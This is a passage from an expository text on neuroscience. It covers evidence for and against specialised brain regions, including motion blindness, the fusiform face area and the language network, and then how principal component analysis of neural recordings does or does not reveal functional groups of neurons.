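LM's damage included V5 but extended well beyond it, as the review *Area V5* points out, so her case alone isn't enough to establish which damage caused her motion blindness. Other evidence links the deficit to V5. Monkeys without area MT fail in much the same way as LM did, including when they must judge the direction of a pattern when only part of it moves coherently. Experimenters have also produced motion blindness by inhibiting V5, according to *Visual Neuropsychology in Development*. Inhibiting the primary visual cortex has a similar but smaller effect, and only at certain moments after the stimulus appears.

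LM provides one half of a double dissociation. The other half requires people who can still see motion but have lost form or colour vision. In 1917 the neurologist George Riddoch reported that nine of his ten patients with gunshot wounds to the back of the brain could see movement in parts of the visual field where they had lost form and colour vision. Zihl and Heywood warn that this doesn't prove a motion area had survived, because moving objects are easier to notice than still ones, and people with diseased retinas or a compressed optic nerve can show the same pattern. But if weakened vision tends to spare motion, general weakness is an even poorer explanation for LM, who lost motion vision.

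Motion vision also depends on areas outside V5. LM could still follow slow movement, and she could perceive some complex forms of motion, such as a person walking in the dark with small lights attached to the joints. In a study of 57 stroke patients, damage to parietal areas was also associated with substantial problems in perceiving motion. *Akinetopsia*, a 2025 review named after the medical term for motion blindness, adds that damage on one side of the brain may be enough to cause the condition, though sometimes only in the opposite half of the visual field. Zihl and Heywood consider V5 the most probable candidate for a motion centre, with other areas contributing. This is functional modularity in the weaker sense, since V5 seems necessary but not sufficient for normal motion vision.

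### The fusiform face area

Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun named the fusiform face area and called it a module in the title of their 1997 paper. They scanned 15 people. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces than to assorted objects. In further tests, each with five people, this patch responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, more to faces than to houses, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands. It still responded more to faces than to hands when people had to watch for repeated pictures, which made them attend to both. These controls rule out several simpler explanations, such as that the patch responds to any body part or to whatever holds a viewer's attention.

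*Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex* (Allison, Ginter and colleagues) reported a similar result from electrodes placed on the surface of the visual cortex in 24 patients. Small regions of the fusiform and inferior temporal gyri produced a distinctive electrical response to faces, but not to cars, butterflies or scrambled pictures. Stimulating the same regions often left patients briefly unable to name familiar faces. That could in principle be a problem with names, so a change in how a face looks would be better evidence that these regions are involved in perceiving faces.

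*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) reports such a change in one patient. Stimulating one site in the fusiform gyrus distorted how he saw his own face in the mirror and a cartoon face on paper. He said one eye "became someone else's". With his eyes closed, the stimulation made him see a face. Stimulating two other face-selective sites in the gyrus, only 1 cm away, had no such effect. Perhaps the current there was too weak or missed the cells that mattered. It is also possible that some face-selective tissue contributes little to seeing faces, which a localiser could not reveal.

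The area also responds to much besides faces. van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, analysed scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. They arranged the responses in a table *X* with one row per image and one column per voxel, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

*X* ≈ *WH*

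Each column of *W* gives the strength of one dimension in every image, and the matching row of *H* gives that dimension's weight in every voxel. No entry in either table can be negative, so the dimensions can only add to one another, which makes them easier to interpret. The researchers kept the dimensions they could match across all four people.

Eight dimensions in the fusiform face area passed this test, and together they explained about a third of the variance in its voxels' responses. The most consistent was for faces. Others were for bodies, groups of people, sports, animals, food and text. Most of the dimensions formed their own clusters within the area, so the non-face responses are spatially organised and not just noise, though they were less consistent from person to person.

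Even the voxels with the strongest preference for faces also responded to bodies and animals. Van Dyck and colleagues found no significant correlation between how selective a voxel was for faces and how few dimensions it responded to. But the correlation averaged 0.23, with more selective voxels tending to respond to fewer dimensions, and four people are too few to rule out a modest link. A voxel with several preferences might also contain separate sets of neurons with one preference each, and the researchers acknowledge that finer measurements could reveal more discrete tuning.

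Khosla and Wehbe, in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, raise a different doubt about what the face area detects. They trained artificial networks to predict responses in several category-selective regions, after removing each region's preferred category from the training images. The predicted responses were mostly still strongest for the missing category. The face area may therefore respond to general visual features that faces have to an unusual degree. This would change our account of how the area works, but face recognition could still depend on the area. Khosla and Wehbe also found that models of the area could be used to tell individual faces apart.

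A longer-running dispute is about expertise. Some researchers think the area helps people make fine distinctions within any class of objects they know well, and that nearly everyone is a face expert. In support, *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* cites evidence that the area becomes more selective for cars, birds, chess and invented objects called greebles as people gain experience with them. Both sides agree that the region is specialised, but disagree over whether it specialises in a kind of object or a kind of processing.

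### The language network and its neighbours

Where a function depends on several separate patches of cortex, researchers usually localise the whole network. These are typical localisers for the four networks on which Han and colleagues base their tests of language models:

| Network | Localiser | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Reading sentences, compared with lists of nonwords | Left frontal and temporal cortex |
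| Multiple demand | A hard version of a task, compared with an easy one | Frontal and parietal cortex on both sides |
| Theory of mind | Stories about a false belief, compared with stories about an outdated photograph | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and along the midline |
| Intuitive physics | Judging which way a tower of blocks will fall, compared with judging the blocks' colours | Frontal and parietal cortex |

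The control condition largely determines what each of these contrasts isolates. Readers have to see and sound out nonwords too, so subtracting the response to nonwords leaves mainly the response to words and grammar. An outdated photograph misrepresents the world much as a false belief does, but involves no mind. In the physics test, people look at the same towers in both conditions and only the question changes.

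Identifying the language network doesn't depend on one particular localiser. Fedorenko and colleagues note that the contrast works for listening as well as reading, and that the same regions appear when researchers look for places whose activity rises and falls together while people rest or listen to stories. Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, contains part of the language network and, close to it, part of the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active as almost any task gets harder.

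Confusing these two parts could explain a well-known claim that Broca's area processes all hierarchical structure, from sentences to arithmetic and music. Structures with more levels are usually harder to process, so they would engage the multiple-demand part whatever the subject matter. The language part responds to sentence structure but is highly selective for language over arithmetic and music.

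The multiple-demand network shows that a region can have a recognisable role without being tied to one kind of content. Its overlap with other networks also makes their borders less clear. In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues introduced the block-tower test and found that the physics regions overlapped with the multiple-demand network, especially the parts involved in planning actions and using tools. The evidence for a separate physics module is weaker than for a separate language network.

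### Syntax and word meaning

If language has its own network, that network may itself contain modules. Many theories propose a region for syntax, the rules that combine words into sentences, separate from the regions that store word meanings, but they disagree about where it is. Fedorenko and colleagues looked for it in 49 people, using three kinds of experiment that earlier researchers had taken as evidence that syntax and word meaning are handled separately.

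In the first experiment, people read normal sentences and sentences in which one verb made no sense, had a grammatical error, or appeared in an odd font. The second used the fact that the brain's response weakens when a stimulus repeats. People read two consecutive sentences that differed only in their words (with roughly the same meaning) or only in their structure (such as active or passive), and the researchers measured how far the response recovered. In the third, people judged whether two sentences that differed in either a word or their structure meant the same thing.

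The researchers used the sentence-and-nonword localiser to find six language regions in each person, then compared the responses:

| Experiment | People | Regions responding more to word meaning | Regions responding more to syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in sentences | 22 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Recovery from repetition | 14 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Judging meaning | 15 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Averaging over a whole region might still hide a small syntax module. The researchers therefore used part of each person's data to pick the 10% of voxels with the strongest preference for syntax within a broad area around each region, and tested those voxels on the remaining data. The preference reappeared in only one area, in the second experiment, and that effect was small and would not remain significant after correcting for testing six areas. The same method found a preference for word meaning in five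 of the six areas in both the first and third experiments, so it could detect a preference when there was one.

Some of the syntax conditions may have been too weak. Grammatical errors in the first experiment produced no more activity than an odd font, and readers often overlook small errors. But the result agrees with other evidence. Shain, Kean and colleagues, in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, also scanned people individually and found that sensitivity to syntax and meaning was spread across the network. In patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, injury to any part of the network leads to similar problems with understanding syntax, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax*.

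Researchers on the other side have designed experiments that change syntax while keeping meaning nearly constant. Matar, Dirani and colleagues (2021), in *Left posterior temporal cortex is sensitive to syntax*, used Arabic, in which adding "the" to neither, one or both of the words for "chair" and "purple" gives "a purple chair", "the chair is purple" or "the purple chair". They measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and found an effect of syntax in the left posterior temporal cortex. Law and Pylkkänen (2021), in *Lists with and without Syntax*, placed the same three nouns either in a sentence or in a longer list, and found more activity for the sentence about a quarter of a second after a word appeared. These designs separate syntax from meaning better than most. But a region that responds to syntax may respond just as strongly to a change of words, so the results don't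 show that any region is selective for syntax.

Fedorenko and colleagues also suggested that the language network is more sensitive to meaning than to form. This claim now needs some qualification, because *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* found that the network responds fully only when readers can work out a grammatical structure, even if they must first reorder scrambled words. The paper describes the network's main function as building meaning through syntax, which would make a separate syntax region unlikely.

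Brain scans did not separate syntax from meaning at the level of regions and voxels, and neither did recordings from the surface of the brain, which have a finer spatial scale. Single neurons could still specialise in one or the other, or syntax and meaning could occupy different subspaces of the same neurons' activity.

### The case against localisation

James Haxby and colleagues made the classic objection to category-selective regions in 2001. They scanned six people viewing faces, cats, several kinds of man-made object and scrambled pictures, and divided each person's data in half. They could identify the category a person was viewing by comparing the response patterns in the two halves, even after excluding the voxels that responded most strongly to that category. They concluded that representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlap, so the face area's response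 is only part of the brain's representation of a face.

Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, argue that the sharp category boundaries come from testing too few kinds of stimuli. They plotted the average response of a face-selective region to nine face concepts and nine object concepts, and found the usual large gap. When they ranked all 720 concepts in the dataset by response, the responses declined smoothly with no gap, and the ten strongest included animals and body parts as well as faces. Some of these responses are less surprising because animals have faces too, but the smooth decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that the region sorts images into faces and everything else.

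Ritchie and colleagues also object that most of these studies use only one task, although what matters in a scene depends on what the viewer is doing. For example, the direction of a stranger's gaze can help the viewer start a conversation or get past that person on a narrow path. They therefore propose that this part of the cortex is organised around broad kinds of behaviour, such as social interaction, navigation and handling objects, and that its responses shift with the viewer's goals. They apply the same idea to the recently reported food-selective regions, which overlap with areas that respond to tools, since people handle both food and tools with their hands.

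This proposal keeps some specialisation, but for behaviours rather than categories. *Are global and specific interindividual differences in cortical thickness* (2019) rejects regional specialisation more thoroughly, describing most parts of the brain as serving several functions. On this view, a group of cells joins a specialised network only while a task lasts, and the specificity comes from the combination of groups.

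Defenders of specialised regions can reply that the brain may not use all the information an experimenter can decode from it. For example, some voxels that prefer houses might also respond slightly more to round shapes. Their activity would help an experimenter guess when a face was on the screen, even if no later stage of face recognition received signals from them. Haxby's result shows that information about faces is available outside the face area, but researchers would need to intervene on that activity to show that the brain uses it.

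This reply can't answer an objection based on brain damage. Ritchie and colleagues point out that people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, rarely have problems with faces alone when tested on a wide range of other objects. They add that stimulation experiments have sampled the same few categories as the imaging studies, so they too may have missed other functions of the regions they disrupted.

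Few injuries are confined to the fusiform face area, so wider problems after a lesion might simply reflect damage to other areas. LM's case avoids this difficulty because her visual deficit was narrow even though her lesion was large.

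## What principal component analysis of neural activity shows

Each voxel in a brain scan contains so many neurons that the scan can't show whether they come in distinct types. Electrodes and microscopes can record individual neurons, but a recording of several hundred is hard to interpret by eye. Neuroscientists usually summarise it with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones. They apply PCA only to the recorded activity, so the results describe the neurons' responses, not wiring or causal dependence.

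### From responses to components

We can carry out PCA by hand on the first three neurons from the earlier table of coloured shapes. Neuron 1 fires for red, neuron 2 fires for circles, and neuron 3's rate is the average of theirs. All three have a mean rate of 6 spikes per second. The first step is to centre the matrix by subtracting each neuron's mean from its row:

| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
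|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Neuron 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Next, we measure how each pair of neurons varies together. If *X* is the centred matrix and *M* is its number of columns, the covariance matrix is

*C* = *XX*ᵀ / *M*

where *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of *C* is the average product of two neurons' centred rates. A neuron paired with itself gives its variance:

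| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Neuron 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

We then find the eigenvectors of *C*. An eigenvector *v* is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that *C* rescales without changing its direction:

*Cv* = *λv*

The number *λ* is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the population's activity in the direction *v*. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second component has the most variance of any direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For these neurons, the components are:

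| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Loading of neuron 1 | Loading of neuron 2 | Loading of neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Second | 16 | 40% | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.82 |

The entries of a component's eigenvector, called loadings, are the neurons' weights in that component. A component's explained variance, or share of the total variance, is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The third component explains no variance because neuron 3's activity is a linear function of the other two neurons' activity.

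We calculate a component's score for each image by multiplying each neuron's centred rate by its loading and adding the results. The first component scores 6.9 for the red circle, −6.9 for the blue square and 0 for the other two images. The second separates the red square from the blue circle. Neither component responds to colour alone or shape alone, although two of the three neurons respond only to colour or only to shape. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on PCA for recordings made outside the skull, warns that the components with the most variance are not necessarily the most relevant to a task.

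In most experiments, each column represents one moment in one condition. Researchers can then plot the scores of two or three components against one another in time order. The resulting curve, called a neural trajectory, shows how the state of the whole population changes during a trial.

### Counting dimensions

The eigenvalues in descending order are called the spectrum. In principle, the number of dimensions is the number of eigenvalues above zero, but noise makes nearly all of them positive in real recordings. The participation ratio is a more useful measure:

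PR = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

Three equal eigenvalues of 1 give a participation ratio of 3²/3, or 3 effective dimensions. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give 10²/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction. The three neurons above have a participation ratio of 1.9.

In *Multi-area activity in mouse motor cortex*, Barrett, Glaser and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare three areas while mice brought food to their mouths with either hand or both. In the area that helps coordinate the hands with the mouth, the first component explained 67% of the variance, compared with 42% and 45% in the two areas that control the forelimbs, and the participation ratio was lower. The pattern of correlations between its neurons also hardly changed with which hand or hands the mice used. Population activity clearly differs between the areas, but a low participation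 ratio doesn't show whether the neurons inside an area form groups.

### Why the spectrum cannot reveal groups

Two small populations make the problem clear. Suppose that two signals, *a* and *b*, are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. A neuron with loadings (*x*, *y*) on these signals has the response *xa* + *yb*. In one population, two neurons carry only *a* and two carry only *b*. In the other, the loadings point in four evenly spaced directions:

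| | Grouped population | Ungrouped population |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0), at 0° | (1, 0), at 0° |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0), at 0° | (0.71, 0.71), at 45° |
| Neuron 3 | (0, 1), at 90° | (0, 1), at 90° |
| Neuron 4 | (0, 1), at 90° | (−0.71, 0.71), at 135° |

The variance due to *a* is the sum of the squared loadings on *a*, which is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 in the grouped population and 1 + ½ + 0 + ½ = 2 in the ungrouped one. The variance due to *b* is also 2 in both. Both populations therefore have two eigenvalues of 2, two of 0 and a participation ratio of 2, so we can't tell them apart from their spectra. But if we plot each neuron as a point with its loadings as coordinates, the neurons in the grouped population fall at only two locations, while those in the ungrouped one don't form clusters.

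The loadings can also mislead. When two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors are equally valid principal components. If the software returns axes halfway between *a* and *b*, every neuron in the grouped population will load on both components and look mixed, even though the neurons still form two clumps. Researchers therefore need to look at how the points are arranged rather than whether each neuron loads on a single component.

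Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, point out that PCA gives every neuron a graded weight on every component, so it draws no boundaries between groups. They tried another way of reducing the dimensionality of activity in artificial recurrent networks: they calculated the correlations between units, divided the units into modules by maximising *Q*, and replaced each module with its average activity. In networks trained on two simple tasks, these averages had mean correlations of 0.89 and 0.95 with the leading principal components, and the two methods produced trajectories that looked very similar.

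A simple trajectory in a few dimensions is compatible with both a modular population and one whose units vary smoothly. Dividing the units into modules with an algorithm doesn't settle which is right, because the algorithm assigns every unit to exactly one module in either case. Tanner and colleagues therefore tested the module boundaries separately, for example by cutting the outgoing connections of one module at a time.

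### Deciding and moving in five brain regions

Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, used loadings to test whether real neurons form two groups, one that chooses an action and passes the choice to another that carries it out. Two monkeys watched 15 tokens jump one by one from a central circle to either of two targets, and had to move a cursor to the target that would end up with more tokens. The monkeys could guess early, and the remaining tokens then jumped faster. In slow blocks of trials, the time between jumps fell from 200 milliseconds to 150 after a guess. In fast blocks it fell to 50, so an early guess saved much more time.

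The researchers applied PCA to 637 neurons from three cortical regions and two parts of the globus pallidus, which belongs to the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. They averaged the trials into just four groups, for left and right choices in slow and fast blocks. Four components explained 80.3% of the variance:

- The first (31.6%) changed as the monkey went from deliberating to moving.
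- The second (25.5%) followed the evidence for one target over the other, and after the decision it reflected only the choice.
- The third (13.4%) distinguished slow blocks from fast ones.
- The fourth (9.7%) rose as time passed, like a growing urge to decide.

The second component had a correlation of 0.92 with the evidence from the tokens before the decision, although PCA used no information about how the evidence developed on different kinds of trial. To check that this wasn't a by-product of the neurons' preferences for left or right, the researchers generated 100 random datasets with the same basic tuning. The highest correlation among the top ten components in each random dataset averaged 0.53, and none reached 0.92.

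They then treated each neuron's loadings on the first 11 components as a point in an 11-dimensional space. For each region, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model to these points. The model describes a distribution as one or more bell-shaped clouds, so separate functional types should appear as separate clouds.

| Region | Neurons | Clouds in the best fit | What the activity reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
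| Dorsal premotor cortex | 291 | 2 | All four components |
| Primary motor cortex | 195 | 2 | All four components |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 53 | 1 | Mostly the evidence |
| Globus pallidus, external part | 45 | 1 | Urgency and commitment, but not the evidence |
| Globus pallidus, internal part | 53 | 1 | Urgency and commitment, but not the evidence |

Differences between the regions suggest that they contribute in distinct ways. In the premotor and motor cortex, neurons that strongly distinguished slow from fast blocks tended to be less sensitive to direction, which is why a mixture model with two clouds fitted better than a model with one. Thura and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the properties of neurons vary continuously within each region. A mixture model can need two clouds to fit a single continuous population with an irregular shape, so the better fit doesn't prove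 that there are two types of neuron. The two-stage theory requires deciding to be separate from moving, and the clouds didn't separate them.

The researchers also ran the analysis on synthetic populations with known categories of neuron, and it identified every category. Its failure to find types in the recorded neurons is therefore fairly convincing for the two motor areas. The evidence is weaker for the other three regions, where the researchers acknowledge that about 50 neurons each may be too few. The study also recorded activity without silencing any neurons, so some of them could still matter more for deciding than for moving.

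### Separating task variables

The component that tracked the evidence in the monkeys also varied with their choice. Mixtures like this are common because PCA does not use what the experimenter knows about each trial. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) presents a version that does. One example uses recordings from 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. The 12 conditions combined six frequencies for the first vibration with two possible decisions.

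Six ordinary principal components explained 69% of the variance but mixed the stimulus with the decision. Two existing methods that use the task variables to choose directions each gave one component for the stimulus and one for the decision. These pairs explained only 23% and 22% of the variance and still partly mixed the two variables.

Ordinary PCA chooses a matrix *D* that compresses the activity into a few components, so that expanding them again with *D*ᵀ reproduces the original as closely as possible. In other words, it minimises

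‖*X* − *D*ᵀ*DX*‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Demixed PCA changes the target. To isolate colour, for example, we would replace each response with the neuron's average response to that colour, which gives a matrix *X*c. We would then minimise

‖*X*c − *FDX*‖²

Here *D* still compresses the activity, but a separate matrix *F* expands it. The method repeats this for each variable of interest.

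In the example with three neurons, *D* can compute the colour from neuron 1 alone, giving +1 for red and −1 for blue. *F* then multiplies this value by 4, 0 and 2, which exactly reproduces the colour averages for neurons 1, 2 and 3. For shape, *D* uses neuron 2 and *F* multiplies by 0, 4 and 2. The two sets of weights in *F* are not at right angles, because neuron 3 responds to both variables. Ordinary principal components are always at right angles, so they could not represent colour and shape this way.

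Demixed PCA is good at showing how strongly a population reflects each variable and when. But a clean colour component is not evidence of a group of colour neurons, as the earlier pair of units with activations *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* shows. The experimenter also chooses the variables in advance, so the method will produce components with those labels even if the brain divides the task differently.

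### Noise and the spectrum of mouse visual cortex

A neuron rarely gives the same response twice, and PCA counts this variation as variance too. If we add independent noise with a variance of 1 to each neuron in the grouped population above, the eigenvalues rise from 2, 2, 0 and 0 to 3, 3, 1 and 1. The participation ratio rises from 2 to 3.2, although the neurons still carry only two signals.

Carsen Stringer's group dealt with this problem by showing mice every image twice. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) describes their recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex as the mice viewed 2,800 natural images. Their method, cross-validated PCA, finds the components from the first set of responses and scores both sets on them. For each component, it multiplies each image's two scores and averages the products across images. Noise in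 the first response is unrelated to noise in the second, so it averages out and leaves only the variance that the images caused.

The variance of the *n*th component was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the variance declined with no sudden cutoff. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the pattern persisted when the group altered the images to remove it. They also proved that if the variance fell off more slowly, the population's responses could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the activity. The mouse's visual cortex may therefore use about as many dimensions as it can without becoming oversensitive.

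Whether 1/*n* fits the eigenvalues well depends on how researchers estimate the small ones. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed the recordings with new statistical tools and found that two power laws fitted better than one. The variance of the later components fell off faster than in the original analysis, so the early ones held more of the signal. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in monkeys as well, but from only 166 neurons.

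### Up to a million neurons

Recordings with more neurons seem to reveal more dimensions. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged one million neurons across the mouse cortex almost simultaneously. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. But the total number of dimensions grew with the number of neurons recorded and showed no sign of levelling off. The additional dimensions had no immediate link to behaviour, and the activity behind them was spread across the cortex in fine-grained patterns.

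*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* found, in contrast, that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons. We can see why from the formula. If *N* neurons each have a variance of 1, and the average squared correlation between pairs is *r*², then the eigenvalues add up to *N* and their squares add up to *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*². This gives

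PR = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*²)

With an *r*² of 0.01, the participation ratio is about 50 for 100 neurons and 91 for 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. In small populations, it grows almost linearly with the number of neurons. Consistent with this, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimensionality grew in proportion to the number of neurons in small groups from the sensory cortex of rats. It grew faster between trials than when the rats were responding to a stimulus. A simulated network with clustered wiring reproduced this difference, but that doesn't show that the rats' neurons were wired in clusters.

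These findings are compatible with those of Manley and colleagues. The participation ratio gives very little weight to low-variance components, so it can barely change while a population keeps gaining such components. The levelling off also depends on additional neurons being correlated with one another as the recorded ones are, which may not be true across a whole cortex.

High dimensionality limits how the neurons could be grouped. If they came in 20 types and all the neurons of a type responded identically apart from noise, their activity could have at most 20 reliable dimensions. Finding hundreds therefore rules out a small number of uniform types, but not looser clusters in which neurons share a general preference and differ in the details.

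### Too few conditions

An experiment can also make cortical activity look simpler than it is. After centring, a matrix with *M* columns has at most *M* − 1 eigenvalues above zero. Four images with one average response each can therefore show at most three dimensions, even if the experimenter records a million neurons. Adding similar images doesn't help much. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports that the dimensionality of the response changed systematically with the complexity of the stimuli. Comparing two areas is only fair if the animal did the same thing during both recordings, and even then the task may evoke more of one area's range of activity than of the other's.

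Arranging a recording as a flat table also loses some structure. In *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) instead kept neurons, conditions and times as the three dimensions of a block of numbers. They reconstructed the block once from a few typical neurons and once from the same number of typical conditions. The typical neurons worked 33% better than the typical conditions for a monkey's visual cortex during 25 films, but 68% worse for the motor cortex during 72 kinds of reach.

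All three visual datasets and all four motor datasets followed this pattern. In simple models, responses driven by outside variables are simplest across neurons, and responses generated by the network's own dynamics are simplest across conditions. A single spectrum would not show this difference between the visual and motor areas, but the difference isn't evidence that either area contains separate groups of neurons.

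### Oscillations that are not there

Some of the most striking pictures from PCA can come from data with no interesting structure. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) analysed a walk of 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. If the walk has *n* steps, the score of the *k*th component at step *t* is proportional to

cos(π*kt*/*n*)

The first principal component of a long random walk is half a cycle of a cosine wave, and the second is a full cycle. Because cos 2*x* = 2cos² *x* − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Other pairs give looping shapes called Lissajous curves. The variance of the *k*th component falls roughly as 1/*k*², so the first component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the participation ratio is 2.5. A researcher who didn't know the data came from a random walk might report a low-dimensional trajectory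 with an orderly turn in the middle.

The neuroscientist Max Shinn called such patterns phantom oscillations in a 2023 paper. They appear in the principal components of data that change smoothly over time or space, even when nothing in the data oscillates. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that very different datasets can have the same principal components, so the components alone can't show what produced the data.

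Small differences in timing have a similar effect. Suppose that every neuron carries the same signal *z*(*t*), but neuron *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and a small time shift *τ*ᵢ. Its response is then approximately

*a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢ*τ*ᵢ*z*′(*t*)

where *z*′ is the rate at which the signal changes. PCA finds a second component shaped like *z*′, although there is only one signal. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), an earlier account of the demixing method, reports a likely case in the vibration experiment. The second and third decision components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. If researchers took these for separate signals, they could also mistake early and late neurons for two functional types.

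Phantom oscillations have some recognizable features. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that each component has its own frequency and that lower-frequency components explain more variance. But slow components can also explain the most variance in real brain dynamics. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* found this pattern in 29 recordings from the cortex and hippocampus, as its model of network activity had predicted.

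It is safer to compare a PCA result with artificial data that have the same smoothness or tuning but no other structure, as Thura and colleagues did for tuning, or to look for independent evidence. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used PCA to follow artificial networks through training. It treated a turning point in the trajectories as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs showed the same trend.

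### Is cortical activity low-dimensional or high-dimensional?

Neuroscientists sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same spectrum. If the variance of 1,000 components falls as 1/*n*, the first 24 hold half of it and the participation ratio is about 34, which makes the dimensionality sound low. But reaching 90% takes about 470 components. Humphries (2020) gives a real example in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*. In another recording of about 10,000 neurons by Stringer's group, 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance during spontaneous activity. The group called this high-dimensional, but 128 is only about 1% of the possible dimensions.

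Humphries distinguishes two claims about reducing the dimensions of neural activity. The weak claim is that it is a convenient way for scientists to make sense of their data. The strong claim is that the brain computes with a few underlying signals, each carried jointly by many unreliable neurons. Counting principal components can't settle whether the strong claim is true, because PCA measures flat dimensions, and activity on a curved surface needs more of them than the surface has. For instance, neurons that track which way an animal is facing can represent the direction as a position on a ring. One number specifies the position, but the ring takes up at least two flat dimensions and possibly many. The count also depends on the length of the time step. When Humphries analysed 95 neurons from a sea slug, longer time steps gave fewer dimensions.

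Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain*, defend a version of the low-dimensional view. They argue that the cortex compresses signals on their way from the primary sensory areas to the limbic areas, which help regulate the internal organs. Along this route, the main type of cortical neuron becomes larger, less densely packed and more widely connected. Detailed maps of the retina, the inner ear and the skin gradually give way to abstract summaries that combine the senses. Signals going the other way expand these summaries into detailed predictions, which shape how the sensory areas process incoming signals. On this account, categorization happens throughout the cortex rather than in a separate module at the end.

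The anatomy makes compression plausible, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the activity has. Having fewer neurons lowers the maximum possible number of dimensions, but even a small area has far more neurons than the number of dimensions anyone has found. Barrett and Miller also cite single-neuron recordings from monkeys, in which signals became more abstract and dimensionality fell along this route. Other results fit less well. Posani and colleagues found high-dimensional activity throughout the mouse's cortical hierarchy. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* criticizes earlier studies for concentrating on the few dimensions with the most variance, and reports that the human visual cortex spreads information over many more.

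Part of the disagreement may be about which dimensions to count. An area could discard most of an image's detail and still have high-dimensional activity, because its neurons also reflect movement, memory and the animal's internal state. To test for compression, researchers would need to measure how many dimensions of the same sensory signal remain from one area to the next, using stimuli varied enough to span those dimensions.

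## Whether neurons within a cortical area form functional groups

The PCA spectrum can't show whether neurons come in types, so neuroscientists also look for clusters among the rows of the activity matrix. Some researchers think the neurons within a single cortical area divide into groups with different functions, while others think each neuron responds to its own mixture of variables. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a packed 2023 conference session on the question, where the intensity of the discussion surprised Lorenzo Posani, one of the organisers.

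### Mixed selectivity with and without types

Neurons can come in types without being specialised. If half the neurons in an area respond like the earlier unit *c* + *s* and the other half like *c* − *s*, every neuron mixes colour with shape, but the population is categorical because it contains exactly two types. If each neuron instead has its own random weights for colour and shape, the population has no types, but a few neurons will respond almost entirely to colour by chance. An experimenter who happened to record those few could easily report a group of colour neurons.

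In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (2022), Kaufman, Benna and colleagues call these two cases categorical and category-free mixed selectivity.

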